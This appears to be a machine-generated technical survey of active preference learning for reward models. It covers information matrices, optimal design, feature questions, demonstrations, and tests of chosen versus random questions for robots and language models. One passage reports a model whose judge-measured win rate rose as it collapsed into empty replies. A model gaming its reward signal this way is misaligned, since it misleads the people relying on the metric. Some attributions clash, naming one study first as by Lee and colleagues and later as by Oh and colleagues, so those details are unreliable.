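2. The slope of p with respect to u is p(1 − p), which makes the slope of the log-probability y − p.
3. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p). The answer y has dropped out.
4. Because u = w·ψ, each derivative with respect to w brings out a factor of ψ, so the curvature with respect to w is the matrix −p(1 − p)ψψᵀ.

Answers are independent given w, so their curvatures add up. Dropping the minus sign gives the information matrix

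H = Σ p(1 − p)ψψᵀ.

After many answers, H⁻¹ approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights. The standard error of a weight is the square root of its diagonal entry in H⁻¹, and the standard error of the predicted reward gap for a question ψ is √(ψᵀH⁻¹ψ). The growing-batch method in the previous section used the same sum without the factor p(1 − p). H depends on the true weights through p, so a robot has to compute H from its current estimate of the weights.

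### Twenty answers that barely touch one weight

Suppose the robot asks ten questions with ψ = (1, 0.2) and ten with ψ = (1, −0.2), and the person is close to indifferent each time, so p is about 0.5. Each question contributes 0.25 × ψψᵀ. The off-diagonal entries cancel, and the total is

H = 0.25 × 20 × [1, 0; 0, 0.04] = [5, 0; 0, 0.2].

The standard errors are 1/√5, or about 0.45, for the first weight and 1/√0.2, or about 2.2, for the second. If the weight vector has length at most 1, an error of 2.2 is larger than the whole range of possible values, so the robot has learned almost nothing about the second weight from the twenty answers. Reducing that error to 0.45 with the same kinds of question would take 500 answers.

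If the feature differences had the same length but pointed along the diagonals, at (0.72, 0.72) and (0.72, −0.72), both standard errors would be 0.62 after twenty answers.

Choosing questions by their effect on H is known as optimal design. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of H, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. It therefore scores a long rectangle and a square of equal area the same. G-optimal design minimises the largest standard error of the predicted reward gap across all available questions. E-optimal design minimises the length of the region's longest axis.

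If (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) are the only two questions available, asking each ten times is the best split by the first two criteria, and no other split gives a smaller error on the second weight. G-optimality would not reveal a problem either, because the reward gap for each available question has a standard error of only 0.63. For a question with ψ = (0, 1), which the robot can't ask, the standard error is 2.2. The robot needs different questions to choose from, because changing the selection rule would not reduce this error.

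### Easy questions early, close calls later

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when a person is undecided and 0.0099 when she is 99% certain. For feature differences of equal length, an answer she is 99% certain of therefore adds about 1/25 as much information to H as one she is undecided about. This seems to contradict the case for easy questions, since query B yielded 0.92 bits even though everyone is 99% certain of their answer to it.

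The two figures differ because H describes only how well an answer separates the true weights from others very close to them. Early on, the belief also contains distant weights that would lead to the opposite answer with 99% probability, and a single answer to query B nearly eliminates half of them. Once only one side remains, all the weights left in the belief would lead to the same answer, so asking again would reveal almost nothing.

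For a narrow belief with covariance Σ, expanding the formula for information gain gives

information gain ≈ 0.72 × p(1 − p) × ψᵀΣψ bits.

On the arc between 22.6° and 45°, this gives 0.007 bits, the same as the full calculation for ψ = (−1, 1.5). So information gain favours easy questions while the belief is wide. Once the belief is narrow, it favours close calls among feature differences of equal length.

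By the same approximation, when p is near 0.5, a question whose ψ has length 1 along the long side of the rectangle yields about 0.015 bits, 10,000 times as much as one along the short side. So with a fallible person, the questions with the most information gain are those that resolve the uncertain direction, provided the robot can produce them.

The 25-fold penalty also applies only if ψ stays the same length. If a pair's trajectories differ in the same way but by more, ψψᵀ grows with the square of the length of ψ, while p(1 − p) shrinks. Their product, the information, peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the person is 92% certain, and is still about half the peak at 99%. But if the person is indifferent, lengthening ψ doesn't change p, so the information keeps growing. The ideal late question therefore offers a large gain on one feature against a large loss on another, balanced so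 that the person can hardly decide.

### What limits the feature difference

A robot can't choose ψ freely, because ψ has to come from two trajectories that the robot could carry out in the same scene. A few seconds of driving allow only limited changes in speed or position.

Suppose a car is ahead in the same lane, and within those few seconds each extra unit of speed reduces the distance by two units. Every question then has ψ proportional to (1, −2), so they all make the same cut. A person with weights (0.2, 0.3) for speed and distance and a person with weights (0.6, 0.5) both have w·(1, −2) = −0.4. They would answer every question in this scene with the same probabilities, however many the robot asked. In another scene, where an extra unit of speed reduces the distance by only one unit, the first person would stay back and the second would speed up.

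In general, if some direction v satisfies ψ·v = 0 for every question asked, then adding any multiple of v to the weights changes no answer. H then has no inverse, and the belief along v depends only on the starting belief and the limits on w. The simplest case is a feature that never varies, such as distance to other cars on an empty road. Features that always rise and fall together are harder to spot, because each one does vary. This does no harm where the undetermined weights don't change the robot's behaviour, but the robot may later meet a scene where they do.

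Some methods deliberately restrict ψ further. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* notes that the most informative questions may show unrealistic driving, so it produces each trajectory by maximising a reward sampled from the belief. This keeps the questions sensible but rules out feature differences that only odd driving would produce.

A feature can also differ between the options shown without affecting the answer. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature in each question its own rationality coefficient, which is zero when the person paid no attention to the feature. Each coefficient multiplies one entry of ψ, so an ignored feature has the same effect on H as one that never varied.

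### Changing the scene

In a scene with a second car close behind, speeding up would increase the distance, so speed and distance would no longer always change in opposite directions. If each extra unit of speed adds two units of distance, ψ is proportional to (1, 2). With ten answers from each scene, again near p = 0.5, H becomes [5, 0; 0, 20] and the standard errors are 0.45 and 0.22. Twenty answers from the first scene alone would leave one direction in weight space undetermined.

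Sadigh and colleagues already let their optimiser set the starting positions and the other car's actions. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, go further and redesign the surroundings, for example by turning grass into gravel on a delivery robot's route. Their method, CRED, runs two searches, one inside the other:

1. It samples weight vectors from the belief and keeps a few that point in very different directions.
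2. In a proposed scene, it plans the best trajectory for each of these vectors.
3. It scores every pair of these trajectories by information gain and keeps the best pair.
4. A Bayesian optimiser, which predicts the score of untried scenes from those it has tried, proposes another scene. After a fixed number of scenes, the person sees the best pair found.

The test used ten simulated users on a 15-by-15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass. The robot learned from one map and drove on three others. After training with both scene design and varied trajectories, its routes earned 0.7% less reward than the best possible routes, compared with 4.4% less when it chose from random trajectories in the original scene. The shortfall was 4.8% with scene design alone and 4.5% with varied trajectories alone, so neither part helped on its own. The test of scene design alone was confounded, though, because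 it paired the new scenes with trajectories generated from the average of the belief, which did worst of all in the original scene.

In a second task, on street networks, CRED reduced the loss from 0.33% to 0.01%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Each of CRED's two parts, used alone, did worse on this task than the simpler methods.

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to a moon lander with adjustable wind, a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and street navigation. They measured the correlation between learned and true rewards over a grid of feature values, and CRED reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 respectively. They also tested versions that drew scenes at random, using as many scenes as the optimiser examined. CRED did better than all of these, except that random trajectories in random scenes were competitive in street navigation.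 Tung and colleagues attribute this to those trajectories not having to reach the goal. Without that requirement, the trajectories covered a wider range of feature differences, but people found them harder to interpret.

Twenty-five people then answered six questions per method in each of two tasks. In the coffee task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED and 0.75 with random trajectories in random scenes, but the difference wasn't significant. In the navigation task, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, a significant difference. People also rated CRED's questions easier, at 6.0 out of 7 against 4.5. But the researchers told participants which objects or roads to avoid, so the study measured how well people could convey an assigned preference by answering the questions.

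Designing scenes takes a lot of computation, because a new set of plans must be generated for each proposed scene. It also assumes, as Tung and colleagues state in the 2025 paper, that the person's weights are the same in the imagined scene as in the real one. But someone who tolerates a robot crossing grass in a picture might object to it on her own lawn.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

In a fixed scene, a robot can still choose pairs whose differences are easy to see, for example by using the cost function from *Asking Easy Questions* that favours differences in one feature.

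Such questions make H nearly diagonal, and each answer bears on one weight. However, if people never erred, a question with ψ = (1, 0) would cut the space where the first weight is zero, so the answer would reveal only whether the person likes or dislikes that feature. On the two-feature arc, where both signs are known, it would reveal nothing. A fallible person's answers reveal more, because she makes fewer mistakes about features she cares about more. With a feature difference of 2, someone whose weight is 0.3 picks the better trajectory 65% of the time, and someone whose weight is 0.6 does so 77% of the time. But the robot would then have to infer the size of every weight from an error rate, and it will overestimate the weight if she gives the same answer to every pair of the same kind. Questions that trade one feature against another avoid this problem, because the cut itself compares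 the two weights.

The earlier tests of this drawback used simulated people, whose reliability depended only on the reward gap and not on how many features changed. The closest evidence from real people is a pilot by Basu and colleagues, in which the rationality coefficient β rose from 1.6 to 5.65 when questions differed in few features and users also named the one that mattered. For a near-tie, information grows with β², so this rise would make each answer about 12 times as informative. If the handful of pilot users were typical, even pairs with much smaller feature differences could be worth asking about.

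### Asking which feature mattered

The extra question in that pilot was the main idea of the paper. After each comparison, Basu and colleagues asked which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. They modelled the answer as

P(feature f) = exp(β_f w_f |ψ_f|) / Σ_i exp(β_f w_i |ψ_i|),

where β_f is a separate rationality coefficient for this kind of question. A feature is therefore more likely to be the answer if it is important and differs a lot between the trajectories. The formula makes sense only if the designer codes each feature so that more of it is better.

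In the overtaking example from the first section, ψ was (−0.2, −0.4, 0.4, −0.3) and the person's weights for heading, lane keeping, speed and distance were (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6). The contributions w_f|ψ_f| are 0.04, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.18. If she makes no mistakes, she names distance, and the robot learns that her weight on distance is at least 1.33 times her weight on lane keeping, at least 1.33 times her weight on speed, and at least two thirds of her weight on heading. Her answer therefore gives three cuts through the origin, while a single comparison gives only one.

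With seven features, a comparison and a feature answer together can provide at most 3.8 bits, compared with 1 bit for the comparison alone. Mistakes greatly reduce the information gained when rewards are small. If β_f is 3.8, as the pilot estimated, the person in the example would name distance only about 30% of the time, barely more than the 25% from choosing at random among four features.

Asking the person which feature mattered most adds nothing if only two features differ and each trajectory is better on one of them, because her choice already shows which difference matters more to her. The extra answer is most useful when several features differ, or when one trajectory is better on everything, so her choice is predictable. It can't help determine the weight of a feature that is the same in both trajectories.

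Basu and colleagues ran simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions. Adding feature answers improved all four of their measures, including regret in other driving scenes. The advantage shrank as the simulated feature answers became noisier, and with random feature answers the method did no better than comparisons alone.

Ten students then answered 20 questions of each kind. In ten test scenes, they preferred the trajectory learned with feature answers 74% of the time. However, students had to give more information for each feature question than for a plain comparison, and the paper doesn't compare the two methods for equal time spent. The participants were also comfortable with the features, which had plain descriptions, but a feature computed by a neural network might have none.

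Letting people say "I don't know" about the feature helped in a simulation with one set of true weights. After 40 questions, the share of belief on weights close to the truth was 0.8 with this option and 0.6 without it. When the robot also accounted for these answers when choosing questions, the share fell to 0.23. Basu and colleagues had expected the better model of the person to help, and suspect that it interacted badly with volume removal.

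Other papers use even more direct questions about features. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot fixes most of the weights and the person sets the remaining few, choosing among hundreds of possible rewards in one answer. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) adds a preference on individual features to each comparison and tests rewards that depend on all six features, three of them, or only one.

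### Starting from a demonstration

A demonstration can supply information about many features before the first question. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, assume that a person is exponentially more likely to demonstrate trajectories with higher reward. Their starting belief is

belief(w) ∝ exp(β_D w·Σφ(demonstration)),

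where β_D describes how good she is at demonstrating, the sum runs over her demonstrations, and w lies in the unit ball. Comparisons then refine this belief. With β_D = 5, a demonstration with features (0.9, 0.3) makes the weights (1, 0) about 20 times as probable as (0, 1).

This formula should divide the probability of demonstrating a trajectory by a total over all the trajectories she could have shown, and that total depends on w. Without this division, the belief points towards the demonstration's features rather than towards weights that would make this trajectory the best one. On the arc with trajectories A, B and C, a person at 30° would demonstrate A, whose features are (1, 0). The belief then peaks at 0°, and each further perfect demonstration of A concentrates it more tightly there, even though demonstrating A shows only that she lies below 33.7°. A feature that has the same value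 in every trajectory also shifts the belief, although it can't carry any information.

Even so, one demonstration saved many questions in simulation. Without a demonstration, the robot needed 30 questions in driving, 35 in moon landing and 20 in reaching with a Fetch arm to align its weights as well as it did with one demonstration and 10 questions. Palan and colleagues describe runs of only 25 questions, so it isn't clear how they obtained the first two figures. Three demonstrations were better than one in moon landing and in the early stages of driving, but worse in reaching. Palan and colleagues attribute the worse result in reaching to poorer demonstrations, which they say moved the belief away from the true weights. The missing term could produce the same effect.

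They also made a poor demonstration less harmful by having the robot keep it as a third option beside two new trajectories. The person ranks all three, and the one ranked highest becomes the third option in the next question. In the driving task, ten of these rankings worked as well as far more than 25 ordinary questions when the demonstration was bad, and as well as about 20 when it was good.

The 15 people in the Fetch study described earlier trained a physical arm twice, once with one demonstration and 15 ordinary questions (no rankings), and once with five demonstrations alone. They thought the robot that had asked questions did the task better, and they preferred to train robots that way in future (p = 0.02 for both), though they didn't find it easier. The robot trained only on demonstrations had often learned to put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. When the obstacle was closer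 to the arm in a test scene, the robot didn't try to reach the goal. All the demonstrations came from one scene, and they didn't show how people would trade off avoiding the obstacle against reaching the goal when the two conflicted. No group trained the robot with comparisons alone, so the study doesn't show how many questions the demonstration saved for real people.

The journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proves that a robot gains the most information by collecting demonstrations before asking questions. The robot can aim its questions at whatever the demonstrations left open, but it doesn't choose what a demonstration shows, so it couldn't use earlier answers to aim the demonstrations. The proof assumes a correct model of how people demonstrate, and the reaching task suggests that this can be a problem.

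### When only the sign of each comparison matters

All these remedies try to pin down weights that ordinary questions leave open, but a learner may not need to know the weights. In the theory paper *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study preferences over pairs of answers from a language model, with the reward again a weighted sum of features. Their learner must correctly predict which answer people prefer in every pair on a fixed list. It therefore needs only the sign of w·ψ for each pair.

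The test case has d questions, each of which varies one feature by one unit. The true weights are all 1 except the last, which is a small number ε below 1/4. Here H is diagonal, and after t answers about one feature the standard error of its weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)t). To be confident of the sign of a weight w, the learner has to get this error well below |w|, which takes a number of answers proportional to 1/w². The weight ε therefore needs about 1/ε² times as many answers as a weight of 1.

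A design-based rule always selects the question whose predicted reward gap has the largest standard error. Because p(1 − p) varies by less than a factor of two across the d questions, the rule selects them all about equally often. It can't stop until the hardest question has the 1/ε² answers it needs, and by then each of the others has roughly as many, so the total is about d/ε².

Zhao and Jun's rule asks the question with the largest value of

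width of the confidence interval on either side of the estimate − |estimated reward gap|.

Once the interval excludes zero, this score is negative, and the rule selects questions whose sign is still uncertain. The d − 1 easy questions need a few answers each and the hard one needs 1/ε², for a total of about d + 1/ε². With ten features and ε = 0.1, this is 110 answers instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

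Zhao and Jun's rule needs fewer answers because its goal is narrower. The design-based rule estimates all ten weights precisely. Zhao and Jun's rule stops refining its estimates of nine of them once the answers show they are positive, so those estimates would be a poor guide to how the person trades one of those features against another. If such trade-offs matter, the designer has to add them to the list. The rule also uses most of its answers where a mistake loses the least reward. With ε = 0.1, the person loses only 0.1 of reward if the robot gets the last comparison wrong, and she would pick the better option herself only 52% of the time. A regret-based method would stop asking about that comparison much sooner.

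The proof also has a gap. Zhao and Jun point out that its confidence interval holds only when earlier answers don't influence which questions come next, but the rule uses earlier answers to choose every question. Slightly wider intervals would probably fix this in the test case, where each answer concerns only one weight. Their other algorithm avoids the problem by repeating all its main-phase questions at the end, and its guarantee adapts to how hard the list is. But the guarantee requires a warm-up of nearly two million answers for the ten-feature case at 95% confidence. In their experiments, they used five answers per feature instead.

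On a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, the simpler rule led to better predictions of held-out preferences than D-optimal design, which did well early and then stopped improving. It also did better than always choosing the pair closest to a tie, which started slowly and caught up late.

A synthetic test of the other algorithm showed why choosing questions by their closeness to a tie is not enough. Of 100 questions with 15 features, 40 were near-ties that shared a single direction apart from the true weights. The closest-to-a-tie rule kept asking those 40, so it collected few answers about the remaining directions. As a result, many of the 60 easy questions still had confidence intervals too wide to determine their sign.

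## Does choosing the questions beat asking at random?

Each of the criteria takes computing time and relies on a model of how people answer. Drawing two trajectories at random needs neither, so random questions are the baseline. Chosen questions clearly beat random ones in some settings and not at all in others. Much of the difference depends on how many unknowns the robot has to estimate and how many answers it gets.

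### How quickly random questions become useless

If two weight vectors are both still plausible and the person never errs, a question tells them apart only if its hyperplane passes between them. If feature differences are equally likely to point in any direction, the probability that a random question does this is the angle between the two vectors divided by 180 degrees, however many features there are. Before the first answer, two vectors are typically 90 degrees apart, so half of random questions separate them. Once the plausible vectors are only 10 degrees apart, one random question in 18 separates them.

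The angle between the remaining weight vectors shrinks much faster when there are few features. After ten perfect halvings of the two-feature arc, only one random question in 1,024 cuts the part still in doubt. With seven features, ten halvings leave a patch about 25 degrees in radius. Two typical vectors in it are still about 30 degrees apart, so one random question in six separates them.

Choosing questions should therefore help most when there are few unknown weights, many answers and few mistakes, because mistakes keep the belief about the weights wide. Random pairs can also do worse than in this calculation, because a real robot's feature differences rarely point in all directions equally often.

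### A few named features

When the reward has a handful of named features, chosen questions usually do better than random ones. In Bıyık and Sadigh's artificial system, choosing questions one at a time worked better than choosing them in batches, which worked better than asking at random. In the user study of redesigned scenes, chosen questions also led to more accurate rewards than random ones, but the difference was significant in only one of the two tasks.

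It is harder to say which criterion is best, because researchers mostly test the criterion they have just proposed on tasks they picked themselves. Bıyık and colleagues' APReL library makes it possible to compare criteria directly. It implements volume removal, disagreement, information gain, regret and Thompson sampling, which aims to find the best trajectory quickly by drawing weights at random from the belief and asking about the trajectories those weights favour. All five choose from the same set of trajectories. This removes the need for a planner, but it limits disagreement and regret to trajectories already in the set. The paper describes the library but does not compare the criteria.

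A comparison of ways to choose questions would need more than one measure, because the best method can change with the measure. In the ten-feature driving test, for example, information gain beat maximum regret on alignment but only tied with it on reward earned, and that tie may not hold in other scenes.

Researchers who use neural networks often measure predictions instead, because a network has no short list of true weights to compare with. The usual score is the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the learned model gave to each answer in a held-out set. Unlike the alignment score, it depends on the length of w. If the true reward gap is 2 on every question, the person picks the better trajectory 88% of the time, and a model with the right weights scores −0.37. A model whose weights point in the right direction but are half as long has a perfect alignment score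 and leads to the same behaviour, but it predicts 73% and scores −0.43.

### People who don't follow the formula

Most simulated people answer according to the formula the robot assumes. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* drew its answers from the logistic model, with the noise set so that roughly 5% to 15% were wrong. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) trained simulated agents on recorded behaviour, and in their main experiments the simulated person always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward.

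The robot uses the formula to update its belief whether it chooses its questions or asks at random, so a wrong formula harms learning in both cases. It can do more harm when the robot chooses, because the robot then also uses that belief to decide what to ask.

Suppose a person's weights lie at 20° on the arc and she errs one time in five, while the robot assumes she errs one time in 100. The first question cuts at 45°, and she gets it wrong. The robot now puts 99% of its belief above 45°, when it should put only 80% there. Because each question splits the robot's belief in half, its next cuts all fall above 45°. Each correct answer roughly doubles the share below 45°, from 1% to 2%, then 4%, 8%, 15%, 30% and 60%. The robot needs six correct answers in a row to move most of its belief below 45°, compared with two for a robot that knew her error rate.

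Random questions would probably repair this mistake sooner, because the robot that chose its questions had stopped testing the region where the person's weights were. About 28% of random cuts fall between 20° and 45°, and one correct answer to such a question brings the two sides roughly level. On average, this takes about four random questions.

The problem grows as the formula gets further from how people actually answer. Maximum regret did well in its 2020 tests even though its flat error rate didn't match how the simulated people answered. The subspace method has settings for how reliable each answer is and how wide the starting belief is. Its predictions improved for a few questions and then got steadily worse when reliability was set too high, and they barely improved when it was set too low.

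Choosing questions worked less well with real answers than with simulated ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* also tested crowdsourced human preference labels on the same 12 control tasks. None of the five learning methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. The paper attributes this to differences between annotators, since a belief with a single peak can't represent several people who want different things. That is plausible, but individual people may also depart from the logistic formula, and pooled labels can't separate the two explanations.

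Shin and colleagues found that pooling answers from people who shared a goal led to better results than most individuals' answers did. In their pilot, six people taught an agent where to go in a maze. Each answered 100 random questions, and the agent then chose which of these answered questions to learn from. They suspect that pooling helped because it gave the agent more questions to choose from. Their best version scored 122.6, against 134.6 for an agent trained on the true reward.

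### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Some preferences don't fit a weighted sum of a few features. In their work on Gaussian processes, Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that plays mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount to the person. A weighted sum would need several features, such as the distance to every target, while a more flexible function needs only the speed and angle of the shot.

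A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions rather than weights. Its kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two trajectories are correlated. Bıyık and colleagues use a kernel based on exp(−θd²), where d is the distance between the two trajectories' features. With θ = 1, this expression is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any comparison, so they fix the reward at zero for one arbitrary set of features, much as the weighted-sum methods fix the length of w.

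An answer still makes a cut, but in a space with one axis for each trajectory's reward. If the person prefers A to B, the robot learns that A's reward is higher than B's, which restricts the rewards to a halfspace whose normal vector has +1 on A's axis, −1 on B's and zero elsewhere. Through the kernel, the answer also changes the robot's estimates for similar trajectories. If the kernel is φ(A)·φ(B), the reward function is a weighted sum with a Gaussian belief over the weights, so the geometry is the same as before. With the mini-golf kernel, the robot learns almost nothing about hard shots from an answer about gentle ones, so it has to ask about many parts of the feature space.

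Choosing by information gain also takes more computation here. With a weighted sum, the robot samples the weights once and can then score every question, but here it would have to sample functions many times for each trajectory. Bıyık and colleagues avoid this sampling with a formula that uses the mean and covariance of the two rewards. They report that their method needed less data to learn than several baselines, in simulation and in a user study with the mini-golf arm. The method suits problems with few features. Its covariance matrix gains two rows and two columns with every question.

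Neural networks handle many more inputs, but their parameters are harder to keep a belief over. The set of parameters for which a network gives A and B equal reward is a curved surface, not a hyperplane. Close to the current parameters it is nearly flat, and its normal vector is

∇r(A) − ∇r(B),

the difference between the two rewards' slopes with respect to the parameters. This takes the place of the feature difference ψ. It changes as the network learns, so one pair of trajectories can make different cuts at different times.

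A network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has about 5,400 parameters. A Gaussian belief over them would need a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries. The subspace method shrinks this to 40,000 by assuming that only 200 directions matter:

1. The robot trains the network on eight answered questions and saves its parameters at 200 points during training.
2. It finds the directions in which the saved parameters varied most, and restricts the belief to these.
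3. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter treats the curved surface as flat near the current estimate and updates the belief.
4. The robot draws 100 networks from the belief and uses them to find the most informative of 150,000 questions.

The paper compares this with four other ways of representing uncertainty. An ensemble trains five networks separately. Dropout trains one network and switches off random parts of it to get different versions. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the trained network, using the inverse of the information matrix as the covariance. The last method samples only the final layer's parameters. Each robot asked 60 questions per task. The table shows how much higher the average prediction score over the run was with information gain than with random questions.

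| Belief | Gain over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 200-direction subspace | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Final layer only | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

The ensemble gained the most from choosing its questions, but it still scored 0.05 below the subspace method when both methods chose their questions. The difference between their gains implies that the subspace method led by about 0.16 with random questions. Improving the belief therefore helped more than improving the questions. The subspace result is also what we'd expect from the angle argument, since 60 answers can't narrow 200 unknowns very far.

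Choosing the questions added only about two minutes to a ten-minute run, but it made little difference to the policies trained on the resulting reward models. All of the methods led to policies of similar quality, which were as good as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the true reward.

Behaviour can be a poor measure of a learned reward for another reason. Shin and colleagues replaced the true rewards in standard benchmark datasets with zeros or one constant value, and on many tasks the agents did about as well as before. In one hopping task, the score was 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with the constant. Learning from recorded data resembles copying it, so the reward hardly matters if the data already show good behaviour. On such a task, a reward learned from random questions, or from no questions at all, would look fine.

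Shin and colleagues kept five tasks where training with a useless reward substantially hurt performance. They averaged scores over three runs, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. Choosing questions by disagreement within an ensemble beat random questions on four of the five tasks. In the simpler maze, for example, it scored 93.5 against 78.2. In the fifth task, directing traffic at a highway merge, random questions scored 110.1 and disagreement scored 89.0. In their discussion, they nevertheless say that disagreement beat random questions on all five.

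Information gain with an ensemble beat random questions on three of the five tasks. With dropout, disagreement beat random questions on one task, and information gain beat them on none. Choosing questions with dropout also did no better than asking at random in the subspace comparison, so dropout probably estimates the uncertainty poorly. Disagreement here counts how many networks rank each trajectory higher and ignores their confidence. Five networks can give only three scores, 0, 0.16 and 0.24, so many questions would tie for best.

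### Language models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested question selection on language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They used online direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between its own replies without a separate reward model. Reward models and three sizes of GPT-5, rather than people, picked the better reply.

Each run used 10,000 examples about avoiding harm, being helpful or following instructions. It trained for 625 steps of 64 comparisons each and used every comparison four times, so it had about 10,000 labelled comparisons. The baseline labelled random pairs of replies. The active method first kept the prompts for which the model's replies were least predictable, then chose the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. A reply's implied reward depends on how much more likely training has made it.

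The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts for which the judge preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, judge and task, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The tables report three runs for each combination. With the largest GPT-5 as judge and the 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 54.7% with random selection and 49.0% with active selection, so active selection left the model no better than it started.

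In one run, the win rate of a two-billion-parameter model rose from 0.50 to over 0.70 even as the model gradually stopped answering, until all 16 sampled replies were empty. Oh and colleagues therefore also tested general ability on standard benchmarks. With that model and judge, scores fell by 9.6 points on average under random selection and did not fall under active selection, which they take as a sign that active selection can prevent collapse.

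The evidence for this is weak. The random runs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, about what you would get if one of three runs lost nearly 30 points and the other two lost nothing. In another combination, active selection lost 9.4 points on average while random selection gained 1.1.

These results are evidence against one selection rule more than against choosing questions in general, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one. The rule favours pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. Under the logistic model, these are the pairs whose answers the current model already predicts most confidently. A rule based on information gain would choose such a pair only if other plausible models disagreed about the answer, but this method does not maintain a probability distribution over models.

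Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, report gains with a method that does keep a belief over the weights. They trained a reward model based on a language model with 70 million parameters, and applied the Laplace approximation to its last layer, which has about 512 parameters. In place of the robot, a language model writes several replies to a prompt. The method draws rewards from the belief and picks the reply with the highest draw. It then picks a rival by favouring strong replies, by choosing the reply whose predicted chance of winning varies most across the belief, or by a mixture of the two. That variance is the useful part of the volume removal score. The full score also rewards the person's own uncertainty.

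After 1,400 comparisons, the baseline, which compared random pairs, predicted 56.1% of held-out answers correctly, and the best of five mixtures predicted 59.7%, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons and a single run, the figures were 54.9% and 63.5%. Picking the best mixture by its test score overstates the method's advantage, but all five beat the baseline at both sizes. All of these reward models were weak, since guessing would score 50%. The baseline's accuracy also fell with more data, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise. The labels came from another reward model.

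Cercola and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicts answers, whereas Oh and colleagues measured what the trained model writes, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Better predictions made no difference to the policies in the subspace experiments, and they might make none here.

Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons why random selection does so well. The current model's replies are already relevant to what it has to learn, and a model trained on so much text needs only a little steering. They didn't test either explanation, for example by repeating the experiment with weaker models. Cercola and colleagues used a far smaller model, which did gain from chosen questions. That result is consistent with these explanations, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm them.

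Based on the angle argument, another possible reason is that ten thousand answers are too few to narrow down the millions of parameters that training adjusts, so most random pairs still teach the model something. There is also limited variety to select from, because both replies in a pair come from the same model and answer the same prompt.

Whether active selection is worth the extra time depends on who labels the pairs. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, one cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 with random selection. That extra time is not worthwhile when a program labels the pairs almost for free. But if each cycle covers a batch of 64 comparisons, active selection adds less than three seconds per comparison, which is less time than a person would take to read two replies. With human labelers, a rule that reduced the number of labels needed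 would therefore be worth the extra time, but the rule they tested did not reduce it.
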